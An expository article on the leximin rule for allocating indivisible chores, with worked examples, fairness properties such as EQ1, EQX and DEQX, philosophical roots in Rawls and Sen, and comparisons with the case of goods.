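# The leximin rule for dividing indivisible chores: fairness, efficiency and computational cost

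## The chore-division problem and the leximin rule

Chore division is the problem of dividing unwanted tasks among people who must together complete all of them. Flatmates face it when they share out cooking, cleaning and repairs, as do the parties to a climate treaty when they split up the work of cutting emissions. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples and credits the recreational mathematics writer Martin Gardner with introducing the problem in 1978. In the classical version, people may split a chore into pieces of any size, so one person can mow 40% of a lawn and another the rest. An indivisible chore must go whole to one person, which often makes exact equality impossible and leaves a choice among many imperfect divisions.

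The leximin rule is one way to make that choice. It picks the division that makes the worst-off member of the group as well off as possible. If several divisions tie, it picks the one that is best for the second worst-off member, and so on. The rule has a strong record for goods, meaning items that people want. In 2019, Freeman and colleagues found that it gives nearly equal benefits without waste whenever everyone places some positive value on every good. But results about goods do not carry over to chores just by making the values negative. In 2020, Chen and Liu's *The Fairness of Leximin in Allocation of Indivisible Chores* still described the fairness of leximin for chores as unknown.

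### The model

There are n agents (the people or parties who share the work) and a set M of m chores. Agent i has a cost cᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for each chore x. The cost may stand for hours, money or plain dislike. Costs are additive, which means that the cost of a bundle S is the sum of the costs of the chores in it:

cᵢ(S) = Σ cᵢ(x), summing over all x in S.

Additivity is a simplification, because two errands on the same street can take little longer than one, and the fifth hour of ironing can be worse than the first. Much of the literature states the same model in utilities instead of costs, so a cost of 4 becomes a utility of −4, and only the signs and the direction of the inequalities change.

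An allocation A = (A₁, …, Aₙ) gives every chore to exactly one agent, and some agents may get nothing. If chores could be left unassigned, the group could leave them all undone, which would bring everyone's cost to zero and leave no problem to solve. Requiring a complete allocation matters less with goods, because leaving a good unassigned only wastes it.

Each of the m chores can go to any of the n agents, so there are nᵐ allocations. Two agents with three chores have 8 possible allocations, while five agents with twenty chores have about 95 trillion. This growth suggests that finding the leximin allocation can be computationally hard.

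The smallest case is enough to show most of the ideas. Take two agents and three chores, P, Q and R, with these costs:

| | P | Q | R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Agent 2 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

Agent 1 hardly minds P and dislikes the other two chores. Agent 2 hates P and finds Q and R easy.

### Comparing allocations from the top down

The leximin rule compares allocations by the agents' costs for their own bundles, sorted from highest to lowest. For an allocation A, these sorted costs are s₁(A) ≥ s₂(A) ≥ … ≥ sₙ(A). Of two allocations A and B, the leximin-better one has the lower cost at the first position where their lists differ. An allocation is leximin if no other allocation is leximin-better. The rule therefore minimises the highest cost first. Its name comes from the version for utilities, which maximises the lowest utility first.

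Here are all eight allocations of P, Q and R, from best to worst by this comparison:

| Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Sorted costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | 1 | 4 | (4, 1) |
| P, Q | R | 11 | 2 | (11, 2) |
| P, R | Q | 11 | 2 | (11, 2) |
| Q | P, R | 10 | 19 | (19, 10) |
| R | P, Q | 10 | 19 | (19, 10) |
| Q, R | P | 20 | 17 | (20, 17) |
| P, Q, R | nothing | 21 | 0 | (21, 0) |
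| nothing | P, Q, R | 0 | 21 | (21, 0) |

The leximin allocation gives P to agent 1 and both Q and R to agent 2, at costs of 1 and 4. It ranks first because its highest cost, 4, is lower than the highest cost in any other allocation (11, 19, 20 or 21). The order further down the table is less comfortable because leximin ignores total cost. It ranks costs of 20 and 17, which total 37, above costs of 21 and 0, which total 21.

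In this instance a cruder rule, "make the highest cost as low as possible", would have picked the same winner. It does not always do so well. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla share a flat and have these costs:

| | Drains | Cooking | Ironing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Carla | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Somebody has to clear the drains, so the highest cost cannot fall below 10. If Anna clears them, Ben cooks and Carla irons, the sorted costs are (10, 1, 1). If Ben and Carla swap chores, the sorted costs are (10, 6, 6). A rule that compares only the highest cost ranks these allocations equally, even though Ben and Carla are each better off in the first. Leximin also compares the second-highest costs, so it picks (10, 1, 1). *Fairly Wired* (2025), a work on dividing electricity, uses "egalitarian" for the rule that considers only the smallest utility and treats leximin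 as a refinement of it.

The refinement always rules out this kind of waste. If a change lowers one person's cost and raises nobody's, then at least one entry in the sorted list goes down and none goes up. The changed allocation is therefore leximin-better, so the original was not a leximin allocation.

A leximin allocation always exists because there are finitely many allocations. There may be several, but they all have the same sorted costs. If two of them had different lists, one list would have the lower entry at the first difference, so the other allocation would not be leximin. Who bears which cost can still vary. For example, if there is one chore and two agents each assign it a cost of 1, giving it to either agent is leximin, with costs (1, 0) or (0, 1). Freeman and colleagues write that the utilities induced by a leximin allocation are unique. For indivisible chores, the sorted list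 of utilities is unique, but each agent's own utility may not be.

### Where the rule comes from

Leximin has roots in both the mathematics of cake-cutting and moral philosophy. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, credit Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier (1961) with the first study of leximin for a divisible resource. A cake can be divided in infinitely many ways, so a sequence of better and better divisions might never reach a best one. Dubins and Spanier showed that, under mild conditions on how people value pieces, the set of achievable values is compact, meaning it is bounded and contains its limit points, so a leximin-optimal division exists. Indivisible chores need no such theorem because there are only finitely many ways to assign them.

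In philosophy, the leximin rule is related to John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only where they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls (1999), in a revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, also gives a version that handles ties, which he credits to Amartya Sen. Under this "lexical difference principle", society first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, for equal welfare of the worst-off, that of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. Rawls thought that "in actual cases this principle is unlikely to be relevant", because if the better-off stand to gain a good deal from a change, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to the less advantaged.

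That is plausible for a tax system, which a legislature can adjust by small degrees, but much less so for indivisible chores. Nobody can take over a tenth of Anna's drains, so her cost stays at 10 whatever Ben and Carla do, and the later comparisons determine the choice.

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, states the rule almost exactly as writers on fair division now use it, rank by rank from the worst-off upwards. He applies it to utilities, whereas Rawls had used an index of "primary goods" such as income, opportunities and powers. According to Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Sen had distinguished the plain rule from its lexicographic version in 1974 and introduced the name "leximin" in 1976.

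Rawls's work supports the leximin rule only loosely. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that people generally read the difference principle as leximin, but that Rawls did not mean it that way. He had in mind the total or average benefit to a least advantaged group that includes more people than the strictly worst off.

Sen's argument for leximin starts from equality. If a, b, c and d are four utility levels from highest to lowest, a pair of people at a and d is more unequal than a pair at b and c. This comparison requires only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. A preference for the less unequal pair, together with some further axioms, leads to leximin.

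Sen also criticized the rule. As Gilardone recounts, he found priority for the worse-off person appealing when two people's interests conflict, but much less so when one person's interests conflict with everyone else's. The same concern applies to chores. Suppose five people can have costs of either 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 or 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8. Leximin selects the second list, which lowers one person's cost by 1 unit and raises the combined cost of the other four by 28. Someone who rejects that trade has a reason to reject the rule, or at least to check the total costs before using it.

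### Tests of fairness and efficiency

Leximin is a rule for choosing an allocation, and researchers assess the fairness of its choices separately by checking them against a small set of properties. In the table, i and k stand for any two agents, and Aᵢ∖{x} is agent i's bundle with chore x removed. An agent with an empty bundle automatically passes every test of her own burden.

| Property | Condition | In words |
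|---|---|---|
| Equitability (EQ) | cᵢ(Aᵢ) = cₖ(Aₖ) | All agents bear the same cost. |
| EQ up to one chore (EQ1) | cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ) for some x in Aᵢ | Taking one well-chosen chore from i brings her cost down to k's or lower. |
| EQ up to any chore (EQX) | cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ) for every x in Aᵢ with cᵢ(x) > 0 | Taking any costly chore from i, even her lightest, does the same. |
| Envy-freeness (EF) | cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ) | No agent would rather have another's bundle. |
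| EF up to one chore (EF1) | cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ) for some x in Aᵢ | Taking one well-chosen chore from i ends her envy of k. |
| EF up to any chore (EFX) | cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ) for every x in Aᵢ with cᵢ(x) > 0 | Taking any costly chore from i ends her envy of k. |
| Proportionality (PROP) | cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(M)/n | By her own costs, each agent does at most 1/n of the work. |
| PROP up to one chore (PROP1) | cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cᵢ(M)/n for some x in Aᵢ | Each agent is within that share after losing one chore. |
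| Pareto optimality (PO) | No allocation B has cᵢ(Bᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Aᵢ) for every i, with < for at least one i | Nobody's cost can fall unless somebody else's rises. |

Relaxed versions of envy-freeness and equitability exist because the exact versions cannot always be satisfied when chores are indivisible. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) notes that envy-freeness can fail with one chore and two agents, since whoever gets the chore envies the other. Equitability fails in the same case. EF1 and EQ1 allow an imbalance if hypothetically removing one chore would eliminate it. The chore is removed from the worse-off agent's bundle, whereas with goods an item is removed from the better-off agent's bundle. Duplicated-chore equitability builds on a different comparison, which leaves the heavier bundle unchanged and adds a copy of one of its chores to the lighter one.

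The second allocation in the list of eight, which gives P and Q to agent 1 and R to agent 2, shows how the tests differ. The agents bear costs of 11 and 2, so the allocation is not equitable. It satisfies EQ1 because removing Q would leave agent 1 with a cost of 1, which is below 2, but it fails EQX because removing P would still leave her with 10. Agent 1 also envies agent 2, since her bundle costs her 11 and R would cost her only 10. Removing either chore ends the envy, because it leaves her with a cost of 10 or 1, so the allocation is EFX. Her proportional share is 21/2 = 10.5. Her cost exceeds that share but falls within it once she drops a chore, so PROP1 holds. Agent 2, with a cost of 2, has no complaint under any of these tests.

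EF1 implies PROP1. Let x be the chore in agent i's bundle that costs her most. Under EF1, her cost without x is no higher than her cost for any other agent's bundle. Summing these inequalities over the other n − 1 agents and adding her cost without x to both sides shows that n times her cost without x is at most her cost for all the chores except x, which is at most cᵢ(M). The proof uses only agent i's costs, so it does not rely on equitability.

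Papers differ in how EQX and EFX treat zero-cost chores, which can cause confusion. The conditions above follow Freeman and colleagues in removing only chores that cost the agent something. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Xia and colleagues, 2026) allows the removal of any chore. Suppose one agent has two chores, with costs 5 and 0, and another agent has none. The first agent satisfies EQX if only the cost-5 chore can be removed, but fails if the zero-cost chore can be removed too, because removing it leaves her cost at 5.

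Pareto optimality concerns waste and does not depend on how evenly the costs are divided. In the running instance, giving Q and R to agent 1 and P to agent 2 produces costs of 20 and 17. These costs are close, and the allocation satisfies EQX because removing either of agent 1's chores would leave her with a cost of 10, and removing P would leave agent 2 with none. But if the agents swapped bundles, their costs would fall to 1 and 4. The gap is 3 in both cases, so a rule based only on the gap would rank a very bad allocation equal to the best one. A stronger property, fractional Pareto optimality, also excludes improvements that split chores between agents.

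Leximin can pick a Pareto optimal allocation that is less equal than another Pareto optimal one. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, proved that in a Rawlsian society of two classes, maximising the position of the less advantaged class gives the same result as choosing the efficient arrangement with the smallest gap. Their two classes are a more favoured one and a less advantaged one, but with chores the heavier load can move from one person to the other, and the equivalence breaks down. Suppose agent 1 has costs of 1, 4 and 100 for three chores and agent 2 has costs of 101, 1 and 3. If agent 1 does only the first chore, the agents' costs are 1 and 4. If she does the first two, they are 5 and 3. Both allocations are Pareto optimal and the second has the smaller gap, but leximin picks the first because its larger cost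 is 4 rather than 5.

### Whose costs count, and on what scale

In the table, the definitions of equitability and envy-freeness differ by one subscript. The right-hand side is cₖ(Aₖ) for equitability, which is what k's bundle costs k, and cᵢ(Aₖ) for envy-freeness, which is what k's bundle would cost i. Hosseini and colleagues describe the first comparison as interpersonal and the second as intrapersonal. Checking for envy requires only each person's own view of the bundles, while checking equitability requires assuming that a cost of 4 to one person is as burdensome as a cost of 4 to another.

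The two notions can disagree. The leximin allocation of P, Q and R has costs of 1 and 4, which is not equitable, but neither agent is envious because the other bundle would cost 20 for agent 1 and 17 for agent 2. If the agents swap bundles, the costs are 20 and 17, which satisfies EQX even though each agent envies the other. The notions coincide only when all agents have identical costs, since cᵢ and cₖ are then the same function.

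Like equitability, leximin requires different people's costs to be comparable, because its first step puts them into one list and sorts them. Economists had long been wary of such comparisons. Gilardone describes how Lionel Robbins attacked them as unscientific in the 1930s and how Sen later defended them. Leximin's requirement is fairly modest, since it compares only levels of cost, not differences between them. Applying the same increasing function to every agent's bundle cost, such as squaring them all, would not change the ranking of allocations.

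Rescaling only one agent's costs, however, can change which allocation leximin picks. Suppose agent 2 reports her costs in units a third as large, so that P, Q and R cost her 51, 6 and 6. This changes neither her preferences nor who envies whom. But the allocation that had costs of 1 and 4 now has costs of 1 and 12, while giving agent 1 one of Q and R as well as P leads to costs of 11 and 6. Since 11 is less than 12, leximin now picks the second allocation, which gives agent 2 one fewer chore.

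The usual safeguard is normalisation. Costs are normalised when

cᵢ(M) = cₖ(M) for all agents i and k,

so that everyone assigns the same total to all the chores together. In the running instance both totals are 21. Dividing agent 2's inflated numbers by 3 restores that total and, with it, the original leximin allocation. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai distinguish in this way between "absolute" leximin, which uses the values as they stand, and "relative" leximin, which first divides each person's values by her total. Hosseini and colleagues call normalisation a mild assumption. Freeman and colleagues call it natural in practice, though none of their theorems depends on it.

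Normalising costs is a mild mathematical step, but it makes the moral assumption that doing all the chores would be equally bad for everyone. If an injury makes every task twice as hard for one flatmate as for the others, normalisation halves her costs, so she gets no relief for the injury. Sen objected that utilitarianism neglects people who are worse off overall, and leximin with normalised costs can neglect them too.

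## What leximin guarantees about equal burdens, and what it does not

The leximin rule makes the largest burden as small as possible, which results in equal burdens only in some instances. In the rest, it limits how unequal burdens can be, but the limit is looser for chores than for goods, and leximin can fail even EQ1. This is because a chore may be a very different burden for the person who has it than for the person it might move to.

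### Equality without waste

A leximin allocation is Pareto optimal, because a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody improves the sorted list of costs. Chen and Liu use the same argument. One step needs care, because the change may reorder the agents in the list.

Suppose allocation B makes no agent worse off than allocation A and at least one agent better off. The r agents with the highest costs under B each bear at least sᵣ(B) under B, and therefore at least that much under A. So sᵣ(A) ≥ sᵣ(B) for every r. The total cost is lower under B, so the lists differ, and B has the lower entry at the first position where they do.

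Nothing in the proof depends on additive costs or on a common scale, so leximin's choice is Pareto optimal whatever units each agent uses.

Freeman and colleagues note that leximin finds an allocation that is both equitable and Pareto optimal whenever one exists. To see why, let E be such an allocation, in which everyone bears the same burden t, and let L be a leximin allocation. Nobody bears more than t under L, because otherwise E would be leximin-better. If anybody bore less than t, L would be a Pareto improvement on E, which is impossible because E is Pareto optimal. Everyone therefore bears exactly t under L.

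The guarantee does not cover equal allocations that waste effort. Suppose agent 1 has costs of 1 and 5 for two chores and agent 2 has costs of 5 and 3. If each takes the chore she finds harder, both bear a cost of 5. If they swap, agent 1 bears 1 and agent 2 bears 3. Leximin picks the second allocation, which leaves both agents better off.

### Moving one chore

Most instances have no allocation that gives everyone an equal burden, so it is more useful to ask how much the burdens can differ. Freeman and colleagues answer this by considering what happens when a single chore moves from one agent to another.

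Let x be a chore in agent i's bundle that costs her something. Suppose that agent k could take it over and still bear less than i bears now:

cₖ(Aₖ) + cₖ(x) < cᵢ(Aᵢ).

Moving x from agent i to agent k lowers i's cost below its old value, t. Agent k's cost may rise, but it stays below t, and nobody else's cost changes. In the sorted list, the entries above t therefore stay the same, and one fewer entry equals t. The first change in the list is a reduction, so the new allocation is leximin-better.

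Agent i does not have to be the worst-off person in the group. Suppose three people bear burdens of 12, 9 and 3, and the second gives the third a chore that is a burden of 2 to the giver and 5 to the recipient. The burdens become 12, 7 and 8. The sorted list improves at the second position, from (12, 9, 3) to (12, 8, 7), although the total burden rises by 3.

Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong price of anarchy*, use a more general version of this step, with computing jobs in place of chores and machines in place of people. If a change affects only some of the machines, and each of those ends up with a load below the highest that any of them had before, the sorted list of loads improves.

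No allocation is leximin-better than a leximin allocation, so a leximin allocation leaves no transfer of this kind to make. For every pair of agents i and k, and every chore x in i's bundle with cᵢ(x) > 0, it must satisfy

cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ) + cₖ(x).

Freeman and colleagues call this condition equitability up to any duplicated chore (DEQX). The right-hand side is k's cost for her own bundle together with a copy of x. The weaker condition, equitability up to one duplicated chore (DEQ1), requires the inequality to hold for at least one chore in i's bundle, rather than for every chore.

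The restriction to chores that cost i something is necessary. Suppose agent 1 has costs of 0 and 5 for chores X and Y, and agent 2 has costs of 1 and 6. Leximin gives both chores to agent 1, for costs of 5 and 0. Giving agent 2 a copy of X would raise her cost only to 1, which is still below agent 1's cost of 5. Moving X to agent 2 would leave agent 1's cost unchanged and raise agent 2's from 0 to 1. Freeman and colleagues define a stricter variant, DEQX⁰, that also applies to zero-cost chores, and this leximin allocation does not satisfy it.

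Copying a chore may look like an odd way to define fairness, but Chen and Liu use it to define EFX for chores. In their version, agent i must not envy k once k has a copy of any chore that i dislikes. With additive costs this is the same as removing the chore from i's bundle, because

cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ) + cᵢ(x) and cᵢ(Aᵢ) − cᵢ(x) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ)

are the same inequality. That works only because both sides use i's costs. Under equitability, removing x from i's bundle changes the comparison by cᵢ(x), and copying it into k's bundle changes it by cₖ(x), and these numbers can be far apart.

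### Four limits on the gap

All four conditions limit the gap cᵢ(Aᵢ) − cₖ(Aₖ), where i is the agent with the higher cost. "Costly" here means costly to i.

| Property | The gap is at most |
|---|---|
| EQ1 | i's own cost for the heaviest chore in her bundle |
| EQX | i's own cost for the lightest costly chore in her bundle |
| DEQ1 | the highest cost that k assigns to any chore in i's bundle |
| DEQX | the lowest cost that k assigns to any costly chore in i's bundle |

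The limits in the first two rows depend on the costs of the agent who has the chores, and the limits in the last two rows depend on the costs of the agent who does not. Three allocations of chores P, Q and R show that neither pair of properties implies the other. Agent 1's costs for them are 1, 10 and 10, and agent 2's are 17, 2 and 2.

| Costs to agents 1 and 2 | Heavier bundle | Gap | Owner's costs for its chores | Other agent's costs for them | Satisfies |
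|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Q, R (agent 2) | 3 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 | DEQ1, DEQX |
| 11 and 2 | P, Q (agent 1) | 9 | 1, 10 | 17, 2 | EQ1, DEQ1 |
| 20 and 17 | Q, R (agent 1) | 3 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 | EQ1, EQX |

The first row is the leximin allocation. It satisfies DEQX but not EQ1, because removing Q or R from agent 2's bundle leaves her with a cost of 2, while agent 1 bears only 1. The last row is the wasteful allocation, which gives each agent the work she hates. It satisfies EQX but fails even DEQ1, because agent 2 could take over Q and bear 19, still less than agent 1's 20.

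With three or more agents, the duplicated-chore properties are also harder to check. To check EQ1, it is enough to compare each agent with the one who bears the least. Freeman and colleagues point out that this shortcut does not work for DEQ1. Suppose Dana bears a burden of 10, Eve 1 and Finn 4, and each of Dana's chores would be a burden of 20 for Eve but 1 for Finn. Comparing Dana with Eve, who bears the least, reveals no violation, because a copy of any of Dana's chores would raise Eve's burden to 21. The allocation still fails DEQ1, because a copy of one of Dana's chores would raise Finn's burden only to 5, which is less than Dana's 10.

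### When leximin satisfies EQ1 and EQX anyway

DEQX limits the gap by k's cost for every costly chore in i's bundle, including the one that k minds least. This gives two sufficient conditions. In a leximin allocation:

- EQ1 holds between i and k if k's cost for at least one costly chore in i's bundle is no higher than i's cost for her heaviest chore.
- EQX holds between them if k's cost for at least one costly chore in i's bundle is no higher than i's cost for her lightest costly chore.

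The contrapositive of the first condition limits who can have an EQ1 complaint against a leximin allocation. If agent i has one against agent k, then every costly chore in i's bundle would cost k more than i's heaviest chore costs i. The overloaded agent therefore always minds her chores less than the other agent would.

It also follows that leximin can only just miss EQX when two people have nearly the same costs for each chore. Subtracting cᵢ(x) from both sides of the DEQX inequality gives

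cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) − cₖ(Aₖ) ≤ cₖ(x) − cᵢ(x).

The left-hand side is the amount by which i's cost still exceeds k's after x is removed, and the right-hand side is how much more x costs k than it costs i. If no two agents' costs for the same chore differ by more than 1, the allocation misses EQX by at most 1.

Similar costs do not quite guarantee EQ1, however. Take these normalised costs:

| | S | T | U | All three |
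|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Agent 2 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 31 |

Leximin gives S and T to agent 1 and U to agent 2, for costs of 20 and 9. Removing S or T leaves agent 1 with a cost of 10, which is 1 more than agent 2's, so EQ1 fails by the most that the inequality allows. The next-best allocation gives agent 1 only S, for costs of 10 and 20. It satisfies EQ1 and has the same highest cost, but leximin ranks it lower because its second-highest cost is 10 rather than 9.

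Some variety in cost among the chores in i's bundle is enough to prevent such near misses. Suppose each chore costs k at most twice what it costs i, and i's heaviest chore costs her at least twice as much as her lightest chore of nonzero cost. Then k's cost for that lightest chore cannot exceed i's cost for her heaviest, so EQ1 holds between them in a leximin allocation.

When all agents have identical costs, the conditions always hold and a leximin allocation is EQX. The same is true in a somewhat wider class that Hosseini and colleagues call "restricted additive", where each chore has a base cost and each agent's cost for it is either that amount or zero. For example, a night shift might cost everyone the same except the people who are happy to work nights. If a chore costs agent i anything, it cannot cost agent k more, so DEQX implies EQX, provided that EQX covers only the removal of chores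 with nonzero cost.

### How unequal the costs can be

Freeman and colleagues demonstrate that leximin can fail EQ1 with a different instance, which has three agents and four chores:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

The leximin allocation gives c₁ to agent 1, c₂ and c₃ to agent 2, and c₄ to agent 3, at costs of 1, 4 and 2. The proof shows that each of these assignments is forced. An allocation at least as good cannot give any agent a cost above 4. So c₄ must go to agent 3, since it would cost the others 5 and 11, and c₂ must go to agent 2, since it would cost either of the others 5. Adding c₃ would raise agent 3's cost from 2 to 5, so c₃ must go to agent 2. Agent 2 then bears 4, which leaves c₁ for agent 1. If either of agent 2's chores is removed, she still bears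 2, which is more than the 1 that agent 1 bears.

In both this instance and the one with P, Q and R, the overloaded agent bears four times as much as the other, but the ratio can be larger. If agent 1's cost for P drops from 1 to 0.01, and agent 2's drops from 17 to 16.01 so that the totals stay equal, leximin picks the same allocation, now with costs of 0.01 and 4, a ratio of 400. Lowering agent 1's cost for P further makes the ratio as large as one likes.

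The gap between the agents' costs is less than 4 in that example, but the gap can grow as well as the ratio. Suppose there are a hundred small chores as well as P. Agent 1 has a cost of 1 for P and 100 for each small chore. Agent 2 has a cost of 9,901 for P and 1 for each small chore, so both totals are 10,001. If agent 2 takes P, it bears at least 9,901. If agent 1 takes P and any small chore, it bears at least 101. Leximin therefore gives P to agent 1, who bears 1, and all hundred small chores to agent 2, who bears 100. Reducing agent 2's cost to 1 would require removing 99 chores.

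All the same, the allocation satisfies DEQX. The gap is 99, and any one of the small chores would cost agent 1 100.

### Why goods are different

Leximin does better with goods than with chores. Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues prove in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* that a leximin allocation is always EQX when everyone places a positive value on every good. An allocation of goods is EQX if, for any two agents, removing any good that the better-off agent values from her bundle leaves her no better off than the other agent.

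Their proof also moves one item, this time from the better-off agent k to the worse-off agent i. Write vᵢ and vₖ for the values that the two agents assign to bundles, and suppose that EQX fails, so that

vᵢ(Aᵢ) < vₖ(Aₖ∖{g})

for some good g in k's bundle. Give g to i. Agent k loses something but stays above i's old level, by the inequality. Agent i gains something, because she places a positive value on g. Both now stand above i's old level, which makes the new allocation leximin-better and contradicts the assumption that the first one was leximin.

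In both proofs, one person gains from the transfer and the other loses, and the argument fails only if the loser ends up as badly off as the worse-off person was before. With a good, the old owner loses, and her loss depends on her own value for the item, which is also the value EQX uses. The new owner's value only has to be positive. With a chore, the new owner loses, and her loss depends on her own cost. EQ1 and EQX use the old owner's cost, so they do not measure this loss.

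If P, Q and R were goods, with the same numbers as values, leximin would give Q and R to agent 1 and P to agent 2, for values of 20 and 17. Removing Q or R would leave agent 1 with 10, below agent 2's 17, so the allocation is EQX. The best way to help the worse-off person is then to give people the goods they value most, and both end up with bundles they value highly. With chores, it is to give people the ones they mind least, and one person may mind her chores much less than the other minds hers.

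The theorem for goods requires positive values because transferring an item does not help an agent who values it at 0. In a counterexample by Freeman and colleagues, agent 1 values three goods at 1 each and the other three at 0, while agents 2 and 3 value only the other three, also at 1 each. Pareto optimality requires agent 1 to get all three goods that only she values. Agents 2 and 3 share the other three, so one of them gets at most one, and the allocation fails EQ1.

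Sun, Chen and Doan (2022) show in *Equitability and welfare maximization for allocating indivisible items* that a planner can still reach EQX in such cases, without lowering the smallest value, by wasting one of agent 1's goods on an agent who has no use for it. For chores, the DEQX guarantee needs no assumption about zero costs because it leaves out the chores that cost their owner nothing.

### Is DEQX a convincing standard?

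Freeman and colleagues introduced DEQX after finding that leximin fails EQ1, and they present it as restoring a formal justification for the rule. A sceptic could reply that they defined the property to fit the rule. DEQX is almost a restatement of the transfer argument, so satisfying it is little independent evidence that leximin is fair.

The condition has an older use, however. Andelman and colleagues study a game in which each computing job belongs to a player who wants it to run on a lightly loaded machine. A job may put different loads on different machines. An assignment is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by moving only her own job. This means that the load on the job's current machine is at most the load any other machine would have with that job added. If the jobs are chores, the machines are people and every cost is positive, this condition is exactly DEQX.

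Under DEQX, the less burdened person also has a reasonable answer to a complaint. If agent 2 points out that she bears 4 and agent 1 bears only 1, agent 1 can reply that she would bear 11 if she took either of agent 2's chores. EQ1 is less practical because it compares the burdens as if one of agent 2's chores had disappeared, when every chore must be done and a chore taken from one person has to go to another.

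Whether agent 1's reply is good depends on what the costs represent. If Q and R involve heavy lifting and agent 1 has a bad back, most people would accept it. If she merely finds them tedious, agent 2 does more work just for minding the chores less. DEQX treats the two cases alike, and the more a person dislikes other people's chores, the larger the gap it allows in her favour. In the instance with a hundred small chores, it lets agent 1 avoid all of them because she dislikes them.

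DEQX is also a weak standard on its own. Suppose three people with identical costs must share six chores that cost 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. One takes both 5s, and each of the others takes a 4 and a 3, for costs of 10, 7 and 7. Moving a 5 would raise its new owner's cost to 12, and no other single move helps either, so the allocation satisfies DEQX. But swapping the two 5s for the two 3s would give costs of 6, 9 and 9. Andelman and colleagues use these numbers to show that a group of players can sometimes gain where no single player can. The leximin allocation is better still, pairing each 5 with a 3 and the two 4s with each other so that everyone bears a cost of 8. EQX is no stricter here, since it coincides with DEQX when costs are identical.

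In a second, more extreme example by Andelman and colleagues, each person has one easy chore, with a small cost ε, and every other chore costs her 1. If everyone does her neighbour's easy chore instead of her own, each bears a cost of 1. No transfer of a single chore helps, so DEQX holds, although the highest cost is 1/ε times what it could be. This allocation is also perfectly equitable, so the example counts against any standard based only on how equal the costs are. Pareto optimality rules it out, which is a good reason to require both properties.

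Leximin guarantees more than DEQX and Pareto optimality. Andelman and colleagues prove that several chores in a leximin assignment can't change hands at once so that each goes to a person whose new total is below the previous holder's old total. Suppose some set of chores could be moved this way, and take the smallest such set. If somebody only received chores, moving one of those chores alone would also meet the condition, which the one-chore argument rules out. If somebody only gave chores away, the others could leave her chores out and have a smaller set that meets the condition. So everyone involved both gives and receives chores. Each person's new total is then below the highest old total among them, so the sorted list improves, which is impossible for a leximin assignment.

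Andelman and colleagues show that with n machines, any assignment that resists all such group moves has a highest load of at most 2n − 1 times the lowest that any assignment can achieve. There is no such limit for assignments that resist only single moves.

Some evidence suggests that people care about equal outcomes. Freeman and colleagues cite an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe in which people deliberated, under a time limit, over how to divide indivisible goods. The divisions they chose were equitable and Pareto optimal far more often than they were envy-free. However, the experiment concerned goods and the outcomes themselves. It did not test whether a person who bears a burden of 4 while her flatmate bears 1 would be satisfied by a guarantee about duplicated chores.

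### What EQ1 would cost

A group that is unhappy with DEQX can require EQ1 instead. Freeman and colleagues prove that every instance with additive, whole-number costs has an allocation that is both EQ1 and Pareto optimal, and they find one with a market-based procedure. EQX has no such guarantee, since P, Q and R have no allocation that is both EQX and Pareto optimal.

For P, Q and R, the allocations that are both EQ1 and Pareto optimal give P and one of Q and R to agent 1, whose cost is 11, and the remaining chore to agent 2, whose cost is 2. Compared with leximin, agent 1's cost is 10 higher and agent 2's is 2 lower. The highest cost rises from 4 to 11 and the total from 5 to 13.

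The burdens are also less equal than under leximin. The gap widens from 3 to 9, and the ratio of the costs rises from 4 to 5.5. The allocation satisfies EQ1 only because agent 1's extra chore costs her 10 and the EQ1 comparison leaves out one heavy chore. Someone who wants people to bear similar costs has no reason to prefer this allocation to leximin's, and agent 1 has a strong reason to prefer leximin's.

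EQ1 requires less sacrifice in the four-chore instance of Freeman and colleagues. Agent 1 could take c₂, agent 2 could take c₁ and c₃, and agent 3 could keep c₄, for costs of 5, 3 and 2. This allocation is Pareto optimal and satisfies even EQX, and its highest cost is only 1 more than under leximin. The market-based procedure stops at a different EQ1 allocation, with costs of 6, 2 and 2, so the increase in the highest cost may depend partly on the procedure used to find an EQ1 allocation.

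For chores, the price of requiring EQ1 has no upper limit, even with normalised costs. Sun and colleagues measure this price as the ratio between the highest individual cost in the best EQ1 allocation and the highest individual cost in the best allocation of any kind. For goods, the corresponding ratio of lowest values is always 1, so requiring EQ1 or even EQX does not reduce the value that the worst-off person can receive.

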